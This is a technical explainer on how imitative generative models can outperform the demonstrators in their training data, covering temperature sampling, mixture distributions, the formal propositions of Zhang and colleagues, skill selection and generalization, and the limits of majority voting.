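# When generative models outperform the human demonstrators in their training data

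## What it means to outperform the people a model learned from

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, usually made by people, to produce new ones of the same kind, such as sentences, images or chess moves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from books, websites and other writing, mostly by predicting how the text continues.

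Under some conditions, a model trained to imitate others scores higher on a task than every one of its demonstrators, the people, programs or simulated agents whose behaviour is in its training data. Researchers call this transcendence. It is surprising because one would expect an imitator to be at best as good as the best demonstrator. The score is the reward, a number that measures how good an answer or action is. A model need not see the reward in training. For example, a chess model can learn from recorded moves alone, and its builders can measure its reward afterwards by counting its wins.

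### Prediction, mixtures and temperature

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token the writer actually used. It does this by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real token, averaged over the data. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 70 writers in 100 continue a sentence one way and 30 another way, the ideal prediction is 70% and 30%. A model that put all its probability on the more common continuation would incur a large penalty in the other 30 cases.

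Since many people supply the data, what a perfect imitator learns is a blend of them, the mixture distribution:

f(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the input, y a possible output, fᵢ(y|x) the probability that demonstrator i responds to x with y, and wᵢ(x) the share of the data for x that comes from demonstrator i. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formally defined the phenomenon and assumed that all demonstrators have equal shares. On the internet the shares are very unequal. The economist Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that people tend to write about what they know, so a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist, about insects like an entomologist, and about astrology like an astrologer.

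To produce an output, the program draws one at random according to the learned probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, changes the odds before the draw. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/T)

Setting the temperature T to 1 leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely output, and as T approaches 0 the program always takes the most likely next output, which is called greedy decoding.

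*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a plain-language account of the same research, uses an example with two demonstrators to show why this matters. Suppose there are three possible moves and only the middle one is good. In illustrative percentages, the first demonstrator plays the left move 60% of the time and the middle one 40%, while the second plays the right move 60% of the time and the middle one 40%. If each contributes half the training data, the mixture is 30% left, 40% middle and 30% right. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, as often as either demonstrator. At temperature 0.5 it does so 47% of the time, at 0.25 61%, at 0.1 90%, and under greedy decoding always. Each demonstrator usually plays badly, but the good move is the plurality answer, the most common one across both demonstrators. The gain depends on the demonstrators favouring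 different bad moves. If both had favoured the left move, greedy decoding would have cut the good move from 40% to zero.

### The argument for a ceiling

The case against transcendence starts from the training objective. A chess player wants to win and a doctor wants the right diagnosis, but an imitative model's loss measures only how well its probabilities match what people did. If players blunder in some position one time in five, the loss penalizes a model that assigns the blunder no probability. Such training doesn't push the model to do better than people, and it pushes the model somewhat toward reproducing their mistakes. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this argument with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, asking whether next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, though he granted that it looks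 that way on the surface.

When all demonstrators have equal shares of the training data and the temperature is 1, the imitator's average reward is the mean of the demonstrators' average rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that it therefore cannot exceed the best demonstrator's average reward.

However, both conditions can fail. Anyone who runs a model can lower the temperature, which is how the same researchers got a chess model to play better than every player in its data. The demonstrators' shares of the data can also differ by subject. Suppose one demonstrator writes only about law, another only about medicine, and each is hopeless at the other's subject. On a test that covers both subjects, a perfect imitator beats them both, even at temperature 1. So the ceiling holds for a particular way of imitating a particular kind of data, but not for imitation in general.

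### The reply from prediction

Another objection challenges the assumption that matching people takes no more ability than people have. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, an exchange with his fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky (2018) argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. He used the example of Shusaku, a celebrated Go player of the nineteenth century. In his view, a program that beats Shusaku would be easier to build than one that imitates his play so well that a scholar could not tell the difference. Similarly, people are much cleverer than pocket calculators but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all the calculator's abilities as well as its own. Christiano agreed, and concluded that a plan for safe AI could not rely on perfect imitation.

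Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes on each line, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder when the primes are large. A model faces a similar problem when a page prints a hash (a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse) before the text itself. More ordinary examples are better evidence. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists who wrote it may have been unable to predict. An author may spend days revising a paragraph, while a model has a small, fixed amount of computation to predict each token. Predicting exactly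 which mistakes a person will make also requires understanding more than that person does.

Prediction therefore keeps rewarding extra ability after a model reaches the human level, which refutes one form of the ceiling argument. But it may reward abilities that no model ever acquires, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, will obviously not factor products of large primes. A reader who reviewed the essay complained that it slides from a claim about the training task, which is prediction, to a claim about what the trained models are. That objection seems right, because the difficulty of perfect prediction is weak evidence about the skill of an imperfect predictor, and all actual models are imperfect. Much human error is also close to random. The best available forecast of a random slip is its frequency, which a model can learn without special insight into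 the person who slips.

A second gap is between what a model could work out and what it outputs. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who performs her character's mistakes without being prone to them herself, but the user of such a model still gets the mistakes. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned from astronomical records a regularity that no astronomer knows. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as a person would, with the person's error. If given the opening words of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position, because such records contain true positions. In his answer to Patel, Sutskever also proposed a way of prompting, which was to ask a sufficiently capable model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. These are conjectures about how to draw ability out of a model, and in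 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people by finding a pattern they had missed.

### Pure imitation and reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pure imitation, where a model is trained only to predict what demonstrators did, with no reward for doing well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training rewards them according to how well they turn out. An attempt better than any human one gets a higher reward than a human-like one, so the ceiling argument doesn't apply. Programs that reached superhuman strength at backgammon, chess and Go by playing against themselves are examples of reinforcement learning, since they were trained directly on whether they won.

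Today's leading language models go through both kinds of training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of an online course on the later stages of training, borrows an image that Yann LeCun introduced in 2016, in which predicting internet text is the bulk of a cake, supervised fine-tuning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers to instructions. The lecture adds that reinforcement learning may take up a larger share of the computing for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In this method, a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics puzzle with the known solution.

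Fine-tuning on answers by paid writers is still imitation, as Cunningham notes, but it changes whose behaviour the model imitates. The writers are mostly not specialists, and giving their answers more weight could make the model lose some of what it had learned from specialists. Training that rewards the answers human raters prefer relies instead on people's ability to judge writing, and people can recognise a persuasive paragraph that they could not have written. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which readers preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the people who wrote those summaries may not have been working to the standard that the raters applied. Some demonstrators are now models themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Claude to write training examples and to rank possible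 responses, and both the examples and the rankings can be used to train later versions.

*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models by the source of truth in their training. Models that learn from human judgment can answer questions up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond, though the paper acknowledges research on transcendence as an exception. Models that learn from testing against the world itself can extend those limits. The paper's examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found new, provably correct algorithms by having language models repeatedly rewrite an algorithm to improve it. When a leading model beats experts, any stage of its training may be responsible, so its success is poor evidence about what prediction alone can do. Models trained without any rewards provide better evidence.

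### Four standards for "superhuman"

Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "better than people." Suppose n people and a model answer a set of questions with numerical answers. Let a be the correct answer to a question, m the model's answer, hᵢ person i's answer, and E the average over all the questions. Error is the squared distance from the correct answer.

| Standard | The model's error is no larger than | Formula |
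|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | E[(m − a)²] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[(hᵢ − a)²] |
| Medium | the error of the averaged answer | E[(m − a)²] ≤ E[((1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ − a)²] |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | E[(m − a)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(hᵢ − a)²] |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | E[(m − a)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (hᵢ − a)²] |

Transcendence corresponds to the strong standard, except that it requires "smaller than" rather than "no larger than". A made-up case with three people and three questions shows how much the standards can differ.

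| | Correct answer | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average of the three | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 26 | 23 | 20 |
| Question 2 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| Question 3 | 60 | 60 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Mean squared error | | 6 | 24 | 24 | 11.3 | 0 |

The average person's error is 18, the mean of 6, 24 and 24. A model with an error of 15 therefore meets only the weak standard. A model with an error of 9 also beats the averaged answer, but not Ana, whose error is 6. A model with an error of 5 beats Ana too. Only a model with an error of 0 meets the super-strong standard here, because at least one person knows the answer to each question.

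Cunningham remarks that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order, and a small change to the table confirms it. If Carla had erred by the same amounts in the other direction, she would have answered 14, 40 and 54. Her own error would still be 24, and the weak, strong and super-strong thresholds would stay the same. But the averaged answers would become 19, 43 and 60, and their error would fall from 11.3 to 3.3. The model with an error of 5 would still beat the best person but would now lose to the group's averaged answers.

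Cunningham expects imitation to reach the first three standards easily, by averaging out noise and by following specialists. He thinks the super-strong standard takes more, such as combining facts that different people hold. In his example, one person has learned exactly how much one feature of a question matters, and a second person has learned the same about another feature. Neither can answer a question that depends on both features, but a model that learned from both their records can. His claim needs a qualification when answers are numbers, because averaging can then be enough. If one person guesses 10 too high and another 10 too low, their average is exactly right and beats them both on that question. The claim holds much better when there is a fixed list of options, because the plurality answer is always one that somebody gave.

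All four formulas require a correct answer that does not depend on what people think. The question of whether a photograph contains a dog has such an answer, and the people who labelled the photograph can get it wrong. But the meaning of an ordinary sentence is roughly whatever readers take it to be, so a model can be more consistent than individual readers but, as Cunningham argues, can hardly be superhuman in the super-strong sense.

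## Proofs of when imitation can beat the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues studied transcendence in a simplified mathematical model and proved four propositions about it. In the model, all k demonstrators face the same distribution of inputs. Each training example pairs an input x, drawn at random from this distribution, with the output y of one demonstrator, chosen at random with probability 1/k. The outputs come from a finite list, such as the legal moves in a chess position. The reward r(x, y) measures how good the output y is for the input x. For every input, some outputs earn a higher reward than others.

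The average reward of a demonstrator or model f on a test is

R(f) = E_x [ Σ_y f(y|x) · r(x, y) ]

where f(y|x) is, as before, the probability that f responds to x with y, and E_x is the average over the test's inputs. Transcendence means that R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ), where f̂ is the imitator and the fᵢ are the demonstrators.

These assumptions favor the imitator. It has unlimited data, it can represent any function from inputs to probabilities, and every possible input appears in training. The last assumption is far from true in chess, where most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique, so a real model has to generalize from similar positions.

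### Equal shares at temperature 1

Proposition 1 is the ceiling from the previous section, and its proof is short. The imitator learns the mixture distribution, which here is the plain average of the demonstrators' probabilities. The average reward is linear in those probabilities, because a model that gives an output twice as often collects its reward twice as often. Therefore

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

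since an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. If three demonstrators score 60, 70 and 80, the imitator scores 70. The proof makes no assumption about the demonstrators' mistakes, so even a very diverse group gives the imitator no advantage at temperature 1.

### Low temperatures

Proposition 2 gives a test for when lowering the temperature is enough. The imitator beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it does so under greedy decoding, which always gives the plurality answer. As the temperature approaches zero, the average reward approaches that of greedy decoding. So if greedy decoding beats the best demonstrator by some margin, the reward at low enough temperatures is within that margin of greedy decoding's and still exceeds the best demonstrator's. Conversely, greedy decoding is the temperature-zero case, so an imitator that beats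 the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature also does so under greedy decoding.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, but the winning output needs only a plurality, which can be far below half the votes. Low-temperature sampling is also closer to a vote in which every demonstrator answers the same question many times and all the answers count. If each demonstrator had instead cast one vote for their favourite move, the earlier example with three moves would have ended in a tie between two bad moves.

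The proposition is also narrow, because an imitator that fails to beat its demonstrators under greedy decoding can still beat them at a moderate temperature. For example, a single demonstrator might take a test with two questions, each with two possible answers, and get the first right 60% of the time and the second 49% of the time, an average of 54.5%. Greedy decoding always gets the first right and the second wrong, which averages 50%. But at temperature 0.25 the imitator gets the first right 84% of the time and the second 46%, an average of 65%. The moderate temperature keeps most of greedy decoding's gain where the plurality answer is clearly ahead and loses little accuracy where the two answers are nearly tied.

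### Removing random mistakes

Proposition 3 applies the test to a single demonstrator who knows the best output but is unreliable. With probability ρ, this demonstrator picks an output uniformly at random, and otherwise gives the best one. If there are n possible outputs and only one is best, the best has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/n and each of the others has probability ρ/n. The best output is therefore the most likely whenever ρ is below 1. Greedy decoding always picks it and so beats the demonstrator, and Proposition 2 extends this result to all sufficiently low temperatures.

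Suppose a chess position has 20 legal moves, and a demonstrator moves at random 90% of the time and otherwise plays the best move. The best move has probability 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 14.5%, and each of the other 19 has probability 4.5%. At temperature 0.5, the imitator squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives the best move 0.145² / (0.145² + 19 × 0.045²), or about 35%. At temperature 0.25 it raises them to the fourth power, and the best move gets 85%.

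| Temperature | Best move, standard formula | Best move, formula in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 6.0% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Limit at 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last column differs because Zhang and colleagues define temperature in an unusual way. The standard formula, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also uses, raises each probability p to the power 1/T and renormalizes. This is the same as applying the softmax function, exp(z/T) divided by the sum of such terms, to z = log p. The transcendence paper instead applies softmax to the probabilities themselves, so z = p. At temperature 1, its formula gives a nearly uniform distribution instead of the learned one, and in this example the temperature must fall to about 0.085 to get back to 14.5%. The proofs still hold, because Proposition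 1 is about the learned distribution itself and the other three rely only on the limit at zero, where the two formulas agree. At other temperatures, the two formulas generally give different distributions for the same T.

Proposition 3 holds even for a demonstrator who moves at random 99.9% of the time. The best move would then have probability 5.095%, against 4.995% for each of the others. An imitator with unlimited data can detect that difference, but a real one would need a huge number of examples of the same or very similar positions.

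The assumption that mistakes are uniformly random matters more. Suppose the same demonstrator still plays the best move 14.5% of the time but makes one tempting blunder 15% of the time. Greedy decoding would then play the blunder every time, so the imitator would do worse than its demonstrator. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models demonstrators whose mistakes can have a pattern. Each demonstrator i acts optimally with an unknown probability αᵢ and otherwise follows a suboptimal policy that all of them share. In one of the paper's settings, every αᵢ is between 0.05 and 0.15. If the suboptimal policy usually takes the same wrong action in some situation, that action is the most common one in the data, and lowering the temperature makes the imitator perform worse there.

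Overcoming such a habit requires information that a vote ignores. The method of Pan and colleagues uses who supplied each action. Better demonstrators take good actions more often than worse ones do, so the way an action's frequency varies across demonstrators is evidence of its quality. This works only if the demonstrators differ in expertise, and the method also needs at least one answer from an expert to tell which of two groups of actions is good. It then trains a model on the resulting scores by reinforcement learning, which goes beyond pure imitation.

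### Demonstrators skilled on different inputs

In Proposition 4, the possible inputs are divided into k separate subsets. Demonstrator i is perfect on subset i and answers at random everywhere else. Every demonstrator still answers all the inputs equally often. For any input, one of the k demonstrators gives the best output and the rest spread their answers evenly over the n possible outputs, so the best output has probability 1/k + (k − 1)/(kn) and every other output has probability (k − 1)/(kn). Greedy decoding therefore gives the best output on every input. It can beat the best demonstrator only if the test includes inputs from at least two subsets, because each demonstrator is already perfect on its own subset.

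With ten specialists and 20 legal moves, the best move has probability 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 14.5%, the same as in the example with one unreliable player. From the moves alone, an imitator cannot distinguish one player who knows the best move a tenth of the time and otherwise moves at random from ten players who each understand a tenth of the positions, so all the figures in the standard column of the table apply to both. However, the specialists must choose at random in positions they do not understand. If the nine who do not understand a position all chose the same wrong move, that move would have probability 90%.

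Greedy decoding can only give the answer that demonstrators already give most often, so these proofs concern how reliably a model gives known answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. The distinction is less sharp over a whole chess game, because a series of common moves can produce a game that nobody has played.

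### Answers longer than one token

The propositions treat an output as a single choice, but a language model generates an answer token by token and applies the temperature to each token in turn. Karan and Du prove that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose 40 demonstrators in 100 answer a question about California with "Oakland", 30 with "San Diego" and 30 with "San Jose", and treat each word as one token. "Oakland" is the most common answer, but 60 of the 100 answers begin with "San", so greedy decoding starts with "San" and can never produce "Oakland". A temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and renormalizes, lowers the probability of "Oakland" from 40% to 31%. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers would raise it to 47%.

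Greedy decoding of text therefore only approximates taking the plurality answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) likewise treats greedy decoding and low temperatures as heuristics for favouring the answers a model is most confident in. Exact sharpening is impractical because there are too many possible answers to compare. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting the answer from a random point onward. They accept each rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely the whole answer is under the model.

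A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), suggests how much the difference matters. On 500 competition mathematics problems, one of the models it tests, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 35.9% at temperature 1, 62.3% at temperature 0.25, and 71.9% with an improved version of the rewriting method. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.4%, 29.5% and 30.2%. Lowering the temperature token by token thus gave most of the gain in mathematics, while neither method helped much in science. This would be expected if the model's most likely answer to the science questions was often wrong. The experiment does not test for transcendence, because it does not compare the model with the people whose writing it learned from.

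### When people write about what they know

Real demonstrators do not all answer the same inputs. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop that assumption and distinguish three ways for an imitator to beat its demonstrators:

- Skill denoising is cancelling errors that differ between demonstrators. All of them answer the same distribution of inputs, and the test contains only inputs that can occur in training.
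- Skill selection is following, on each topic, the demonstrators who know it. They answer different distributions of inputs, but every test input can still occur in training.
- Skill generalization is combining what different demonstrators know into an answer none of them had. The test inputs never occur in training.

By these definitions, Proposition 4 is a case of denoising, even though its demonstrators are specialists. They all answer each question equally often, so the imitator gives the specialist's answer no more weight than anyone else's. It therefore depends on the other demonstrators' answers being scattered.

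Skill selection can work even at temperature 1, where the model samples from its learned probabilities unchanged. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. They write equal amounts, and each writes about their own field 90% of the time, so 90% of the text on each field comes from its specialist. An imitator is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time in both fields, so it scores 86% on the test, higher than either person's 70%.

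The gain disappears if each person supplies half the text in each field. The imitator then scores 70% again, as in Proposition 1. If specialists supplied only 10% of the text in their own fields, the imitator would score 54%, worse than either person. Cunningham thinks something like this happens with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. The result also depends on the test, since the lawyer scores above 86% and beats the imitator when more than 90% of the questions are about law.

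Abreu and colleagues state a general condition for two demonstrators, a and b. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their average rewards on input x, and let w_a(x) and w_b(x) be their shares of the training data for x, which add up to 1. Their Theorem 2.1 is that an imitator at temperature 1 can beat both only if

E_x [ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (w_a(x) − w_b(x)) ] > 0

To prove it, note that the imitator's reward on x is w_a(x) · r_a(x) + w_b(x) · r_b(x). Subtracting each demonstrator's reward and averaging over the test shows that the imitator beats a exactly when

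E_x [ w_b(x) · (r_b(x) − r_a(x)) ] > 0

and beats b exactly when

E_x [ w_a(x) · (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) ] > 0

Adding these two inequalities gives the theorem.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the sum can be positive when only one of its parts is. For example, a test might have a single input, which a always gets right and b always gets wrong, with a supplying 80% of the data. The expression in the theorem then equals (1 − 0) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, which satisfies the condition. But the imitator is right only 80% of the time, so its advantage is 0.8 over b and −0.2 over a, which add up to 0.6. The imitator beats both demonstrators exactly when both separate inequalities hold. Both hold for the lawyer and the doctor, where the imitator has an advantage of 16 percentage points over each.

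Abreu and colleagues describe their condition as a correlation between how much more of the data a demonstrator supplies on an input and how much better that demonstrator is on it. Their formula does not quite match this description, since the counterexample has only one input and so cannot have a correlation. But a positive correlation across inputs is also necessary. If a is at least as good as b on average, the imitator can beat a only by drawing on b disproportionately where b is better. Otherwise the average of w_b(x) · (r_b(x) − r_a(x)) could not be positive. Even a strong correlation may not be enough, because no division of the data lets a temperature-1 imitator beat a demonstrator who is better on every input.

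Selection and denoising can also work together, depending on the kind of mistakes people make. If the lawyer's 10% error rate comes from random slips, the right answer to every legal question has probability 86%, and greedy decoding raises the score to 100%. If the lawyer instead holds fixed false beliefs about a tenth of legal questions, greedy decoding repeats them, because the lawyer supplies most of the text on those questions. The same happens with the doctor's false beliefs about medicine, so the score rises only to 90%. Selection also offers some protection against a misconception that most non-specialists share, provided that specialists write most of the text on the subject.

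### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

The training loss measures only how well a model matches its training data, so two models can have the same loss and disagree about every input outside that data. Any proof of skill generalization therefore needs an assumption about how the model extends what it has learned to new inputs.

Cunningham assumes a linear world, in which a question is a list of features, each equal to 1 or −1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them, such as c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃q₃. People and the model start with the same expectations about each weight and revise them as they see answers. When they cannot tell which of two features is responsible for part of an answer, they divide the credit equally.

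Suppose the true weights are 10, 3 and 2. Dana has observed the answers to (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), which are 15 and 9. The difference of 6 is twice the second weight, so she knows that weight is 3. The other two must add up to 12, but she can't determine each one, so she guesses 6 for both. Eli has observed the answers to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), which are 15 and 11. He knows that the third weight is 2 and guesses 6.5 for each of the others. If both write down only what they observed, a model that learns from their records can solve for all three weights.

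| Question | Correct answer | Dana | Eli | Model, if they record only what they observed | Model, if both answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 11 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 5 | −3 | −2 | 5 | −2.5 |

Both people's answers to the last question are far too low, so their average is too. The model gets it exactly right because the correct answer follows from the three recorded ones: 9 + 11 − 15 = 5.

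The last column shows what happens if Dana and Eli also write down their guesses. Cunningham conjectures that a model trained on both people's answers to every question would learn the average of their estimated weights, as an ordinary least-squares fit does. The model then loses facts that one of them knew, and it misses the new question by 7.5. But its mean squared error over the four questions is still lower (21) than Dana's (32) or Eli's (24.5), because averaging shrinks their largest mistakes. So when Dana and Eli guess outside their expertise, the gain from generalization disappears and a smaller gain from denoising remains.

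The inference depends on the assumption of linearity. Suppose the second and third features also interact, adding 1 to the answer when they are equal and subtracting 1 when they differ. The recorded answers become 16, 8 and 10, and the model predicts 2 for the last question, but the correct answer is now 6.

Abreu and colleagues make a similar argument about chains of facts. One demonstrator may know who wrote a film and another which award that writer received, while neither can say which award the film's writer received. They assume that a model learns the simplest rule that fits its training data, and they measure simplicity by the number of entries in a lookup table. A model can memorize each two-step answer separately, or it can store single facts and look up two in a row, which adds a fixed overhead for the extra step. Composing is simpler once the two-step answers in the training data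 outnumber the single facts by at least that overhead.

Whether a model composes facts or memorizes chains depends on how broad each demonstrator's knowledge is. Suppose ten facts lead to a certain writer and ten lead away from her, which makes 100 possible two-step chains. If two demonstrators each know a different five facts of each kind, each can supply 25 chains, for a total of 50. Memorizing those chains takes 50 entries, while composing takes 20 entries, one for each fact, plus some overhead. If the overhead is small, the model will compose, and could then answer the other 50 chains. If ten demonstrators each know a different fact of each kind, the data contains only ten chains. Memorizing them takes fewer entries than composing, and a model that memorizes them learns nothing about the other 90.

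The argument shows that the model will look answers up in two steps, but not that steps learned from different demonstrators will fit together. In the proof, the training data contain only two-step questions and their final answers, so the model could represent the writer one way in the first demonstrator's chains and another way in the second's. Training on single facts as well, as the same researchers do in their experiments with simulated demonstrators, ties the two representations together. They also note that it is easier to let the model write out the intermediate fact before it answers. Each step is then a question that some demonstrator can answer, so generalization reduces to selection.

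### Mechanisms outside the three modes

Cunningham lists five ways an imitator could beat people: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Cancelling noise is skill denoising, specialization corresponds to skill selection, and interpolation corresponds to skill generalization. Interpolation covers Dana and Eli's case. Cunningham suggests another possible example, translation between two languages when no one person speaks both, though he knew of no explicit confirmation that a model had done it.

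A prior is what a learner expects before seeing any data. In the linear model, an imitator with the same prior as its only demonstrator answers every question just as that person would, provided the person records every observation without error. If the record is partial, the imitator should generally do worse than the person on questions outside the record. With a different prior, it could do better. Dana knew that the first and third weights add up to 12 but split the sum evenly. A model that expected the first feature to matter most could come closer to the true weights of 10 and 2 by learning from her records alone. Because this requires only one demonstrator, it is not a case of combining what different people know. It may be closer to what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which they say their framework does not capture.

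Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgments but cannot put into words, such as what makes a slogan persuasive. In the linear model, people know the true weights tacitly but can state only inaccurate ones. A model that learns to predict their judgments acquires the true weights, and a search over possible slogans can find one that scores higher than any people would write. The extra ability comes from the search for a high score, which is closer to reinforcement learning than to pure imitation, and the proofs about mixtures and temperature do not cover it.

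## Calculations of how large the gain from averaging can be

Propositions 2 to 4 show that an imitator can outperform its best demonstrator when the demonstrators' errors cancel, but they do not establish by how much. The gain depends on whether the demonstrators err on the same questions, and on whether those who err give the same wrong answer.

### Voting between two answers

The oldest calculation of this kind is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose M people, where M is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

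P = Σ_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} C(M, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(M−k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the M voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time. Adding voters pushes the result towards certainty in both cases, but in the second case it is the wrong answer that becomes certain.

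Real voters rarely satisfy the independence assumption, if only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose people are right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote of 101 of them gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, so it scores about 75% instead of the 98% they would get if independent. More voters would not help, and a single demonstrator who scores 80% would do better than the majority. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) state the general rule that as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

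Shared errors can greatly reduce the gain from averaging. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three classifiers that decide whether a speaker at a city council meeting is a member of the public. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The vote was right only 87.7% of the time, one point above the best classifier, because all three rely on the same underlying model. A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

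### The plurality limit

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which 12 of a model's stored answers to a question are wrong. A vote among answers drawn from the store is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 are the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different from one another.

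When each output is a single choice, greedy decoding is right at most as often as the demonstrators' most common answer is right. The gain over the best demonstrator is therefore at most the difference between the accuracy of the most common answer and the best demonstrator's accuracy. Suppose that in some chess position, one of 50 players would find a winning queen sacrifice and 30 would make the same sound but ordinary move. An imitator plays the sacrifice 2% of the time at temperature 1 and never under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature removes rare good ideas along with rare mistakes, because both have low probability.

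Bay and Yearick measured this limit on samples from language models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. About 27% of attempts were right. The most common answer was right for 45% of the problems, but 88% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 256. Voting reached the 45% level after about 64 attempts. More than half the attempts were right for only 20% of the problems. So in more than half of the problems that voting solved, the right answer had a minority of the votes and won because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

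On easier, grade-school problems, the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77% of single attempts right and 87% by voting. These gains are over the model's own single answers, not over the people it learned from. On the competition problems, voting failed where the model's most common answer was wrong. Correlation between attempts was not the obstacle, since one model's repeated attempts at a given problem were almost independent.

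Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting raised the first model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the second's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions respectively. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions, up to 70 percentage points, outweighed many smaller losses. Strong agreement was also an unreliable sign of a right answer. On the questions where each model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

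A real imitator must also learn from limited data which answer is the most common, and near-ties make this expensive. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among K independent answers returns the most common one with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. For two answers that people give 55% and 45% of the time, this guarantees 95% reliability with about 600 votes, and an exact calculation shows that about 270 are enough. At 50.5% and 49.5%, both figures are about a hundred times as large.

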